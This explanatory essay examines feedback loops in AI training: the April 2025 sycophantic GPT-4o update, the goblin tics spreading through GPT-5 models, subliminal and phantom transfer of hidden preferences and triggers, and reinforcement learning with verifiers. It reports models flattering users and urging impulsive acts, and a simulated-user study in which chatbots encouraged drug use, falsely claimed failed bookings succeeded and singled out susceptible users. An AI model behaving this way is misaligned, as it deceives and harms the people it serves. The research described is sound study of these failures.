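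Other assumptions produce a milder result. In *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), 100 simulated authors write with a shared model. The variety of their language falls and then levels off, at a lower level if the model keeps learning from their writing. Making the model's feedback fully personal tripled the final variety, from 0.057 to 0.171. Qiu and colleagues objected that personalisation only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. Both claims can be true, because people can keep differing from one another while a model reinforces each person's habits.

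Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 people and a website that mirrored ChatGPT. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured how varied those concepts were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Over the year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend bent downwards all three times the site switched to a new version of a model. Among the most active 1% of users, version changes were linked to lower variety on all six measures, but the link was statistically significant on only two.

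The result depends heavily on the bends, and a smoothly curving trend can appear to bend at a particular date. In a letter quoted in *Estimating discontinuity in slope of a response function* (2014), Peter Ganong described a placebo test for this method that checks for bends where no policy changed. The test substantially altered the findings of two economics papers.

Even a genuine bend could have several explanations. A new model version may be better at some tasks or respond differently to the same request, and people may change what they ask for. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied 140,000 chatbot sessions from 7,955 users. Users settled early into their own ways of writing to the chatbot, which also changed in response to new model versions. Both could happen without a model having learned its users' beliefs.

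It is also impossible to tell from WildChat whether the new versions learned from people whom earlier versions had influenced, which a feedback loop would require. The variety of topics in someone's messages is a poor measure of what they believe, since a person can ask about fewer subjects without changing their mind about any of them. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why variety dropped. They propose randomised experiments, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users but not others.

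## The April 2025 ChatGPT update trained on thumbs-up ratings

ChatGPT users can give each answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and in April 2025 OpenAI trained a new version partly on those ratings. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, training on their ratings creates a reinforcing loop, like the one in the image experiments. The naive prediction is that each version will be more agreeable than the last.

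The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. This behaviour is usually called sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

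### How the update passed its tests

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared sets of questions. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it.

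Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that OpenAI narrowed many candidate versions to a handful before the A/B tests. Users preferred the answers from the winning version, known internally as HH, and those who had it were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off and was too eager to validate users. OpenAI confirmed that some expert testers had doubts, and said it launched the model anyway because of positive signals from users.

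An A/B test can act as a balancing loop by preventing the release of a worse model. But OpenAI's A/B test measured thumbs ratings, preferences and usage, so a more agreeable model got a better result and was more likely to be released. In effect, OpenAI selected for approval twice, first among answers during training and then among finished models.

User complaints, rather than these measurements, prompted the correction. The complaints began immediately, and one user got the model to say that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. A thumbs-up rates a single answer, and a compliment that pleases someone once may annoy them by the tenth time. OpenAI similarly said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

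### Two loops and their weights

During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. The company believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

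Two loops therefore acted on the share of agreeable answers. User approval formed a reinforcing loop, because agreeable answers scored well and became more common. The primary reward gave sycophantic answers low scores, which made them rarer and so formed a balancing loop. According to OpenAI's explanation, the reinforcing loop began to dominate when the weights changed.

That shift did not need a new loop, because approval was already influencing, through the A/B tests, which models OpenAI released. The update may have added a new link, though. OpenAI called the thumbs signal "additional" in its longer account, but in the shorter one it listed thumbs ratings among its usual training signals.

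*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes such a shift mathematically. In its idealised model, training changes the shares of different answers by the same rule as user selection, with a weight of e^(β × reward), where β is the strength of the optimisation. If all agreeable answers have one reward and all candid ones another, training multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by e^(β × gap), where the gap is the reward for agreeable answers minus the reward for candid ones. Agreeable answers become more common if the gap is positive and less common if it is negative.

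For example, suppose the primary reward scores candid answers one point higher and the approval reward scores agreeable answers two points higher. If approval has a weight of w and the primary reward has the rest, the gap is 2w − (1 − w), or 3w − 1. The table starts from a model that agrees 20% of the time and sets β at 5:

| Weight on approval | Reward gap | Agreeable answers after training |
|---|---|---|
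| 0.1 | −0.7 | 1% |
| 0.2 | −0.4 | 3% |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | 13% |
| 0.4 | +0.2 | 40% |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | 75% |

The dominant loop changes at a weight of one third, so a developer who had raised the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 without trouble could get a very different model by raising it from 0.3 to 0.4. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its weights. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed the update's changes one at a time.

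### Do people reward agreement?

The explanation depends on people rating agreeable answers more highly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. Those with the sycophantic chatbot rated its answers about 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

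*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in users' ratings of Anthropic's Claude. It examined conversations for signs that the chatbot might distort users' beliefs or take over their value judgements and decisions. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for this had higher thumbs-up rates than the baseline.

But the preference for agreement is far from universal. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which a user pushed a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average reward for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers repeatedly picked the highest-scoring of several replies, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the rest. The approval loop can be reinforcing for one question and balancing for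 another, which a single arrow from agreement to approval doesn't show.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would react to an answer with a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight on this reward, and tested each in production on at least a million real prompts. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3.

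| Weight on predicted hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often gave hearts to friendly farewells, so the models learned to say goodbye. The most heavily optimised one sometimes did so in every turn of a conversation. Helpfulness fell even though the weight on it had not changed. This supports OpenAI's claim that a new reward can weaken an old one, because the two compete for influence over the same model. The changes look gradual, but three weights are too few to locate a threshold. The smaller rise in hearts is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 19%.

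### One update and many rounds

The model became more agreeable, as the naive prediction implied. But that prediction is about growth from round to round, and HH was a single update. As far as OpenAI has disclosed, no later model was trained on the ratings that HH received during its few days as the default. The episode shows that changing the reward weights can make a model sycophantic, but not how large the loop gain is from one deployed model to the next.

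Hill and Valentino-DeVries complicate this reading by reporting that OpenAI went back to a March version, called GG, that was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sycophancy may therefore have risen in two successive updates, which would fit either repeated amplification or two successive changes to the training recipe.

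In the retraining equation, x(next) = s + b·x, the same drift can come from feedback or from the developer's changes. Suppose a model's excess agreeableness goes from 0 to 1 and then to 3. A constant push of s = 1 with a gain of b = 2 produces that sequence, but so does a gain of b = 0 if the developer's changes raise s from 1 to 3. Hardt likewise derives limits on what can be learned from a sequence of retrainings when the model's effects vary over time.

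To show repeated amplification, a developer would have to keep the recipe and reward weights fixed for several rounds, collect new ratings on each model, and score every model on the same sycophancy test. It would also need a comparison series, retrained just as often but only on ratings of the first model. If sycophancy rose equally fast in both series, the cause would be a constant bias in the ratings or the training. If it rose faster with new ratings, feedback would be contributing to the rise. Deviations that grew each round would indicate a gain above 1.

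No public record of ChatGPT comes close to this, and the sequence of default models does not look like runaway drift. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, was less validating, and some users then complained that it was cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. By the end of November OpenAI was letting people choose a friendlier personality. Commercial pressure of this kind is another way approval can influence the next model, even if its training uses no thumbs ratings.

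A long upward trend would not establish the cause either. In Claude conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that potentially disempowering exchanges became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. The increase coincided with the release of new models, but the kinds of people who leave ratings may also have changed, and the team drew no conclusion about the cause.

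### Repeated training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already run such a loop for several rounds in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, with language models playing the users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training. In each round, the current model talked to the simulated users, who rated some answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the team trained the next model on those ratings.

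In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved if it encouraged them. In another, a booking assistant's tool failed, and users, who couldn't see the error, disliked being told about it. The original model behaved well in nearly all cases. Within a few rounds of training, the therapy chatbot was encouraging drug use and violence, and the booking assistant was claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The behaviour grew more extreme as training continued. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family also became more harmful.

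This experiment is better evidence of compounding than the ChatGPT update. Training could reward only answers that the current model already produced, so each round's shift gave the next round slightly worse answers to reward. But the experiment lacks the comparison series with old ratings, so it doesn't separate this effect from the simulated users' constant bias.

Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. The rest preferred sound advice, and each user's background appeared in the prompt. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful plans while advising everyone else properly. The other 98% disapprove of bad advice, but they rate only the answers they receive, so their ratings act as a balancing loop only on those answers. Once the model can tell the groups apart, there are in effect two separate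 loops, and the majority's ratings do not correct the advice given to the minority.

This would barely show up in averages. If approval among the susceptible 2% rose from 20% to 90%, overall approval would rise by only 1.4 percentage points. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity.

Adding safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up as much as three quarters of the training data, though it did improve benchmark scores. The team also used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the assistant from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to talk people out of travelling instead. The filter had added a balancing loop against the lies, while training still reinforced another way of avoiding bad ratings.

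These results come from simulated users, which limits how far they apply to real people. Williams and colleagues argue only that a small minority of real users might plausibly give such feedback, and they call one of their other settings unrealistic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, which suggests that a vulnerable minority exists but does not establish that GPT-4o had learned to single them out.

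### When users and model want the same thing

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That might bring the reward closer to what is good for people, but retraining can go wrong even if the two match perfectly. *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics* (Banihashem, Collina et al., ICML 2026) studies a simplified model in which users and the AI have the same goals. In it, users adapt their behaviour to the AI, their prompts only partly reveal what they want, and the developer retrains "greedily", always choosing what looks best on current data and never trying an alternative to learn more about it.

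They proved that in every version of the problem, such a system has some chance of settling on a poor outcome because it explores too little. Suppose a chatbot can answer an ambiguous request in two ways. The first satisfies 60% of users, which the developer knows from long experience. The second satisfies 80%, but the developer has only five ratings of it. There is a 6% chance that at most two of the five are positive. If that happens, greedy retraining abandons the better answer, and no further ratings arrive to correct the mistake.

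In a narrower but still substantial class of cases, Banihashem and colleagues found that the system ends up strictly worse than it started. Neither failure requires that users like flattery or that a deviation grow without limit.

Real users settle early into their own ways of writing to a chatbot, so they may not supply the missing exploration. Zhu and colleagues suggest that someone who gets a mediocre summary from a vague prompt may assume the chatbot can do no better. If they rate the summary as acceptable, that rating trains the next model to treat similar summaries as acceptable.

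## How goblins spread through successive GPT-5 models

The sycophancy episode involved one update, but ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins continued through several models. In November 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and the company checked the new model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few answers asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers since the launch, and "gremlin" 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming, but use of both words rose again with GPT-5.4 and then with GPT-5.5.

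OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes the best-documented case of a production model's habit getting back into training data, but most of its evidence concerns what happened before the data was reused.

### The Nerdy personality and its reward

ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which added a system prompt, an instruction the model reads before the conversation. The "Nerdy" prompt specified an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in others.

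OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style. The company used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither word. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the answers with those words received higher scores from the Nerdy reward. OpenAI did not publish how much higher, but even a slight difference can add up, as users' preferences did in the image experiments.

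The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but OpenAI found that use of both words rose during training by nearly the same relative proportion with and without the prompt. This is good evidence that the habit spread to responses without the prompt. It also implies that this stage of training did not create the 78-fold gap, since equal relative growth leaves the ratio between the two settings unchanged. The prompt itself probably explains much of the gap, because a request for playful language would encourage creature metaphors in almost any model.

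### A fast loop and a slow one

OpenAI described the feedback in five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive verbal tic.
3. The tic appears more often in the answers the model writes during training.
4. Developers use some of those answers as fine-tuning data.
5. The model becomes more inclined to produce the tic.

These steps contain two loops that run at different speeds. The fast loop occurs within a single run of reinforcement learning and needs no reused data. Rewarded answers become more common, so training strengthens them more often. The slow loop connects one model to the next through the fine-tuning examples. Every link in it is positive, so the loop is reinforcing, and the naive prediction is that each model will mention goblins more than the last.

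The audit and the tracking of both words during training are evidence for the fast loop. The evidence for the slow loop comes from OpenAI's search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, which found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The habit had reached the next model's training data, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much difference that made. The company did not publish the number of examples, compare their frequency with that in human writing, or report training a version of GPT-5.5 without them. It also did not say whether GPT-5.5's training still included the Nerdy reward, which could have caused another rise by itself.

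The Decoder reported in *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* that a feedback loop during training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI was more careful, attributing the spread to transfer from the Nerdy training and saying that later training can spread a tic further, especially if developers reuse the outputs.

I suspect that reusing the answers mostly preserved the habit and the reward made it grow. Copying a tic faithfully does not amplify it, so the slow loop could amplify this one only if some step in it favoured goblins again, for instance if OpenAI chose fine-tuning examples by their reward scores.

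### Goblins outside the Nerdy personality

Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. If former Nerdy users then got ordinary answers, the earlier figures imply a fall to about 34% of the previous total. But goblins and gremlins were more common again in GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy personality. A loop diagram of that personality would have shown only its prompt, reward and answers, so people relying on it would have wrongly expected the goblins to disappear when the personality was retired.

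Zhao, Wu and colleagues studied this kind of leak in small models in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026). They had Alibaba's Qwen3-4B answer ordinary requests while always mentioning goblins. They then fine-tuned models on those answers under one system prompt and tested them under that prompt and others. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56% of its answers under that prompt and 39% under the others. When the team instead trained under three different prompts, the two rates averaged 64% and 0.4%. Training under the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt also kept the habit mostly confined to that prompt, with a gap of 62 percentage points between the two rates.

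They propose that a model has a default persona, which also influences its behaviour when a prompt assigns it another role. Training under a prompt that resembles the default would change this shared persona, so the habit would spread. To test this, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state before any fine-tuning. Across 120 fine-tuned models and four kinds of behaviour, habits trained under more distant prompts tended to spread less, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for a Llama model.

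A leak of 0.4% can be consistent with OpenAI's finding of nearly equal growth in both settings, because OpenAI measured relative growth. Models rarely mention goblins unprompted, so even 0.4% could be many times the original rate. The ratio of 64% to 0.4% is 160 to 1, which is not so far from ChatGPT's 78 to 1. A small leak also matters more in a deployed product, because 97.5% of ChatGPT's responses came from outside the Nerdy personality, and those responses contained a third of all its goblin mentions.

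Training under one prompt can also leak more when the model already has the habit. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues first trained the goblin habit with no added system prompt, then trained it again under a specific one. The second stage raised the goblin rate under other prompts from 46% to 68%. In a model without the earlier training, the same stage produced a rate of only 0.4%. If GPT-5 models behave similarly, creature words in their general fine-tuning data would have made any later Nerdy training leak more. But the effect may be very different in size in a large model trained with a slight reward preference, because these small models learned from examples that all mentioned goblins.

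### Fixes that missed GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality about four months after it first counted goblins. It noted that most model bugs show up as a falling test score or a jump in a training measurement, but this one appeared gradually, and a single "little goblin" could be charming. By the time the company found the cause, GPT-5.5 was already in training. As in the earlier delay calculation, the correction was in the right direction but came after the next round had begun.

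OpenAI's four fixes cut different links:

| Fix | Link it cut | What could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring Nerdy | From the Nerdy prompt to users' answers | The habit in other settings |
| Removing the reward that favoured goblins | From creature words to higher scores | Creature words already in the data |
| Filtering creature words from training data | From one model's answers to the next model's examples | Words missing from the filter, and less obvious traces |
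| Adding an instruction to Codex | From GPT-5.5's habit to its answers in Codex | The habit itself |

The Codex instruction told GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that it appeared twice in a system prompt OpenAI had posted on GitHub. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, quoted it on 28 April, the day before OpenAI published its investigation.

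An instruction like this suppresses a habit without removing it. OpenAI published a command that deletes the goblin instruction, for users who wanted the goblins back. Other trained tendencies can also partly survive a contrary instruction. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B until it accepted every harmful request in their test, then added a system prompt telling it to refuse such requests. It still accepted 26% of them, whereas the original model had accepted none.

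The same team tested a way to reduce the habit's spread from the training prompt to other settings, which none of OpenAI's fixes did directly. While training the goblin habit under the helpful-assistant prompt, they penalised any change in how the model answered with no system prompt. Goblins appeared in 61% of Qwen3-4B's answers under the training prompt and 4.5% under the others, compared with 39% under the others without the penalty. Mixing the model's original answers into the training worked about as well. A developer could use either method without knowing in advance which tic a reward will favour.

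### Habits that pass through unrelated data

Filtering out creature words fully breaks the slow loop only if the habit cannot pass to the next model through text without those words. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that some preferences can pass between models through such data, an effect they called subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, followed the same basic procedure. They told a "teacher" model in its system prompt that it loved cats, then asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a "student" on the rest. The student started as a copy of the same base model and never saw the prompt about cats. They then asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

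*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) compares two student models trained on the same 25,800 number sequences by different methods. One was trained with the most restricted form of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. It named cats 87% of the time, compared with only 3% for the student whose training could change every weight.

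Feng and colleagues disputed Nief and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from similar results, that the effect was a fragile by-product of LoRA. With 500,000 different sequences, a student that could change every weight also acquired the preference strongly. Repeating 10,000 sequences 40 times was much less effective for the less restricted students, so the variety of examples mattered, not just the amount of training. A company that keeps generating new training text would supply that variety.

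Nief and colleagues also warn that the effect depends on context, and this warning is harder to dismiss. They trained one of their student models on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student named wolves 98% of the time under that prompt, but only 1% of the time under Qwen's usual prompt.

### Why a shared base model matters

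Cloud and colleagues found that transfer through numbers largely requires the teacher and student to share a base model. They showed why with a small image network. A teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits and had three spare, untrained outputs. A student with the same initial weights as the teacher then learned to match those three outputs on images of random noise. The student became able to recognise digits, although it saw no digits or labels during this training.

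Learning digits changed the teacher's weights, which also changed its spare outputs. A student with the same starting weights can reproduce the changed outputs by moving its weights in a similar direction, and this also gives it some of the teacher's ability to recognize digits. In a network with different starting weights, the same movement would generally have a different effect.

Feng and colleagues tested this limit with a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. A Qwen student trained on them named cats in 57–80% of its answers, depending on the training settings, while a Llama student did so in only a few per cent. The Llama student had named cats in none of 1,000 answers before training, so the preference did transfer weakly between model families.

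Transfer is unreliable even when the teacher and student share a base model. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), George Morgulis and John Hewitt found that a teacher prompted to have a preference passed it on in only one of four models. The method also failed with a more complex bias, that AI is superior to humans. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), however, Jan Dubiński and colleagues transferred letter-counting ability, a hidden trigger and a tendency to hack in a simulated task, though they also found the effect sensitive to the exact set-up.

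### Filtering ordinary text

Chatbot fine-tuning data consists mainly of ordinary answers, which can carry a preference in more ways than numbers can. In an experiment called phantom transfer, Andrew Draganov and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference, such as for Catholicism, and had it answer everyday requests. They removed every explicit reference to the subject, but student models trained on the filtered answers still acquired the preference, including students from other model families. Jürß and Liò (2026) note in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* that none of the filters tested reliably removed the bias, even when the person filtering knew what it was.

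At least some of this influence comes from meaning that the filters missed. Feng and colleagues found words such as "grace", "reverence" and "discernment" in about one in 200 of the released Catholicism examples. When they made a new dataset with the same teacher and a stricter AI filter, students trained on it named Catholicism about half as often.

These results make it plausible that some of the goblin habit could survive OpenAI's filter. A model that often uses creature metaphors may also tend to use a whimsical tone or certain kinds of comparison, and training on those could make goblins more likely even if the data mentions no creatures. The kind of transfer seen with numbers would matter most if successive models started from the same base model, and OpenAI has not said whether GPT-5.5 shares one with its predecessors. Nobody has published the direct test, which would be to remove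 the creature words from a goblin-prone model's answers, fine-tune another model on them, and count how often it mentions goblins.

If such a link exists, inspecting the examples one by one may not reveal it. Jürß and Liò looked for a trace in the dataset as a whole. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted the numbers for an unbiased model's answer to the same request, and averaged the differences. They then listed the 20 terms closest to this average. When the unbiased model was a version of the teacher, the list included a term related to the hidden preference 97% of the time, with false alarms in 7% of comparisons with other subjects. When they had to use different models, the figures were 57% and 11%.

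This method would be easier for OpenAI than for outsiders because OpenAI has its own earlier models. But it would have to choose the comparison model carefully. OpenAI first measured the goblins in GPT-5.1 and suspects that they began earlier. If the comparison model already had the habit, subtracting its answers would hide part of the habit from the auditors.

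## Models trained on their own checked answers

Training on their own outputs damaged many of the models described so far, but it also produced today's reasoning models. Developers train these using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several answers to a problem, and each one earns a reward only if a verifier finds it correct. The verifier may be a program that compares the final answer with an answer key, a set of tests for code, or a proof checker. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) credits OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 with pioneering the method, which is now standard for mathematics.

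A better model writes more correct answers, which give it more to learn from. This loop has no negative links, so it is reinforcing. The naive prediction is a runaway increase in accuracy.

### From STaR to reasoning models

The Self-Taught Reasoner (*STaR*; Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) was an early version of this method. The researchers gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, 9,741 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and ten worked examples of how to reason towards an answer. They kept the model's reasoning whenever it ended in the correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on that reasoning, and used the fine-tuned model to write the reasoning for the next round. The best model scored 72.5%, compared with about 37% for GPT-J with only the worked examples and 60% for GPT-J trained to answer directly. A model 30 times larger, fine-tuned on the same task,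 scored 73.0%.

GPT-2 lost nearly all its vocabulary when it was repeatedly trained on X-ray reports it had generated. Zelikman and colleagues used a similar loop but checked the model's answers against the correct ones.

Questions that the model never answered correctly contributed nothing to its training, so improvement eventually stopped. The team therefore gave the model the correct answer as a hint for each question it had missed, asked for reasoning that led to that answer, and added the reasoning to the training data without the hint. When trained to add numbers of up to five digits, GPT-J began with less than 1% accuracy on two-digit sums and reached 89.5% overall after 16 rounds.

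Newer methods also learn from failures. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares each answer's reward with the average for the model's answers to the same problem. Training then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. A problem whose answers are all right or all wrong still provides no training signal. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used a similar algorithm on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training on problems with known answers at least roughly doubled the model's accuracy on three sets of competition problems outside its training data.

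### What the verifier adds

If a verifier passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the next model reproduces the mix that passed, the odds of a correct answer triple every round, because 0.9/0.3 is 3. A model that starts at 20% correct reaches 43%, 69%, 87% and 95% over four rounds. Images that users prefer spread by the same rule, with users' preferences in place of the verifier's pass rates.

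Let x be the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, φ the share of correct answers that pass and ψ the share of wrong answers that pass. Then

x(next) = x + log(φ/ψ)

This is the retraining equation with a gain of exactly 1 and a constant push from the verifier. The push comes from outside the loop because the model's outputs don't change the answer key or the tests.

If correct and wrong answers pass the check equally often, training does not shift the model toward either, and if wrong answers pass more often, the model gets worse. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the same boundary for reinforcement learning from φ − ψ, the difference between the two pass rates. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), this difference also sets the strength of the training signal. In the example, the difference is 0.6, so the signal is 60% as strong as with a perfect verifier.

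Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, found a stricter condition for one round of training. They studied classifiers that choose between two labels and learn from an unlimited amount of data that another model has labelled. If that model gets a share p of the labels wrong, the filtered data contain correct and wrong labels in the ratio (1 − p)φ to pψ. The correct ones are in the majority if

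p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

Below this breakdown point, the new classifier is perfectly accurate, and above it, the classifier learns the exact opposite of the true labels. The breakdown point is 50% without a verifier, 75% with the verifier in the example and 100% with a perfect verifier.

By this rule, training should fail for a model that starts at 20% correct, since its error rate is 80%, but the outcome depends on how the next model uses its data. One round of filtering triples the odds of a correct answer, which makes 43% of the labels correct. A model that samples in proportion to its data is then right 43% of the time and can improve again in the next round, but a classifier that always picks the more common label is always wrong.

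When there are many possible wrong answers, even a poor verifier can help. Feng and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices (numbers that characterise a matrix). About 20% of its predictions were correct to within 1%. New networks trained on its unchecked predictions did worse than the original, even with 10 million examples, while using a perfect verifier nearly doubled the accuracy. The new network did better than the original once the verifier let through no more than about 54% of the wrong predictions. The two-label formula would have allowed only 25%. The wrong eigenvalues probably did less damage because they differed from one another, whereas in a two-label task every mistake supports the same wrong label.

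A stronger model is not necessarily a better verifier. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on an eighth of a collection of news articles with human summaries, then had it summarise the whole collection. A model trained on the eighth of these summaries that overlapped most with the human ones did better than one trained on every human summary. Selecting summaries by Llama-2's own confidence also produced a better model than the original. Selecting them by the confidence of a fine-tuned Llama-3, which wrote better summaries, worked about as well as choosing at random.

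Real test suites for code also let some faulty programs through. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that these errors did not grow during training in any of three model families, as the theory predicts for a verifier that still favours correct programs, but they did not shrink in two families. Nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on particular tasks, so the overall average concealed the problem. Training with a verifier also improves only what the verifier checks. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that rewarding correct final answers does not ensure that anyone can check the reasoning, or that the answer depends on it.

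### Checking one's own answers

Checking an answer can be much easier than generating one. Checking a finished sudoku grid takes a few seconds, for example, even if filling it in took a long search. A model might therefore improve by checking its own answers. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this with the "generation-verification gap", the rise in accuracy when a model keeps only the answers it rates as good.

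On 4 × 4 sudoku puzzles, the largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, solved 8.8% and gained 17 percentage points from filtering its own answers. Versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained almost nothing. Applying sudoku's simple rules still takes some reasoning, which the smaller models may have lacked. A model has little basis for recognising a fact it never learned, and on trivia questions the gain was below one point at every size, even though the largest model answered 41% correctly.

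Song and colleagues then trained models repeatedly on answers that had passed the models' own checks. On school mathematics problems, the gap was nearly zero after two or three rounds for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, so filtering answers with those checks brought almost no further improvement.

### Gains that stop as variety runs out

A reliable outside verifier doesn't produce unlimited gains either. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code. On average, 76% of the improvement came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. So did 73% of the fall in entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a model's next token is. They fitted the relation between the two as

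R = b − a·e^H

R is accuracy on test problems, H is entropy, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and its training data. Like perplexity, e^H expresses uncertainty as a number of equally likely tokens. Suppose a is 20 and b is 65. A model as uncertain as one choosing between two equally likely tokens scores 65 − 20 × 2 = 25%. At 1.5 tokens it scores 35%, and at 1.1 it scores 43%. When entropy reaches zero, e^H is 1 and the score reaches its maximum of 45%.

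Cui and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200, with a typical error of about one percentage point. Changing the training algorithm did not change the curve.

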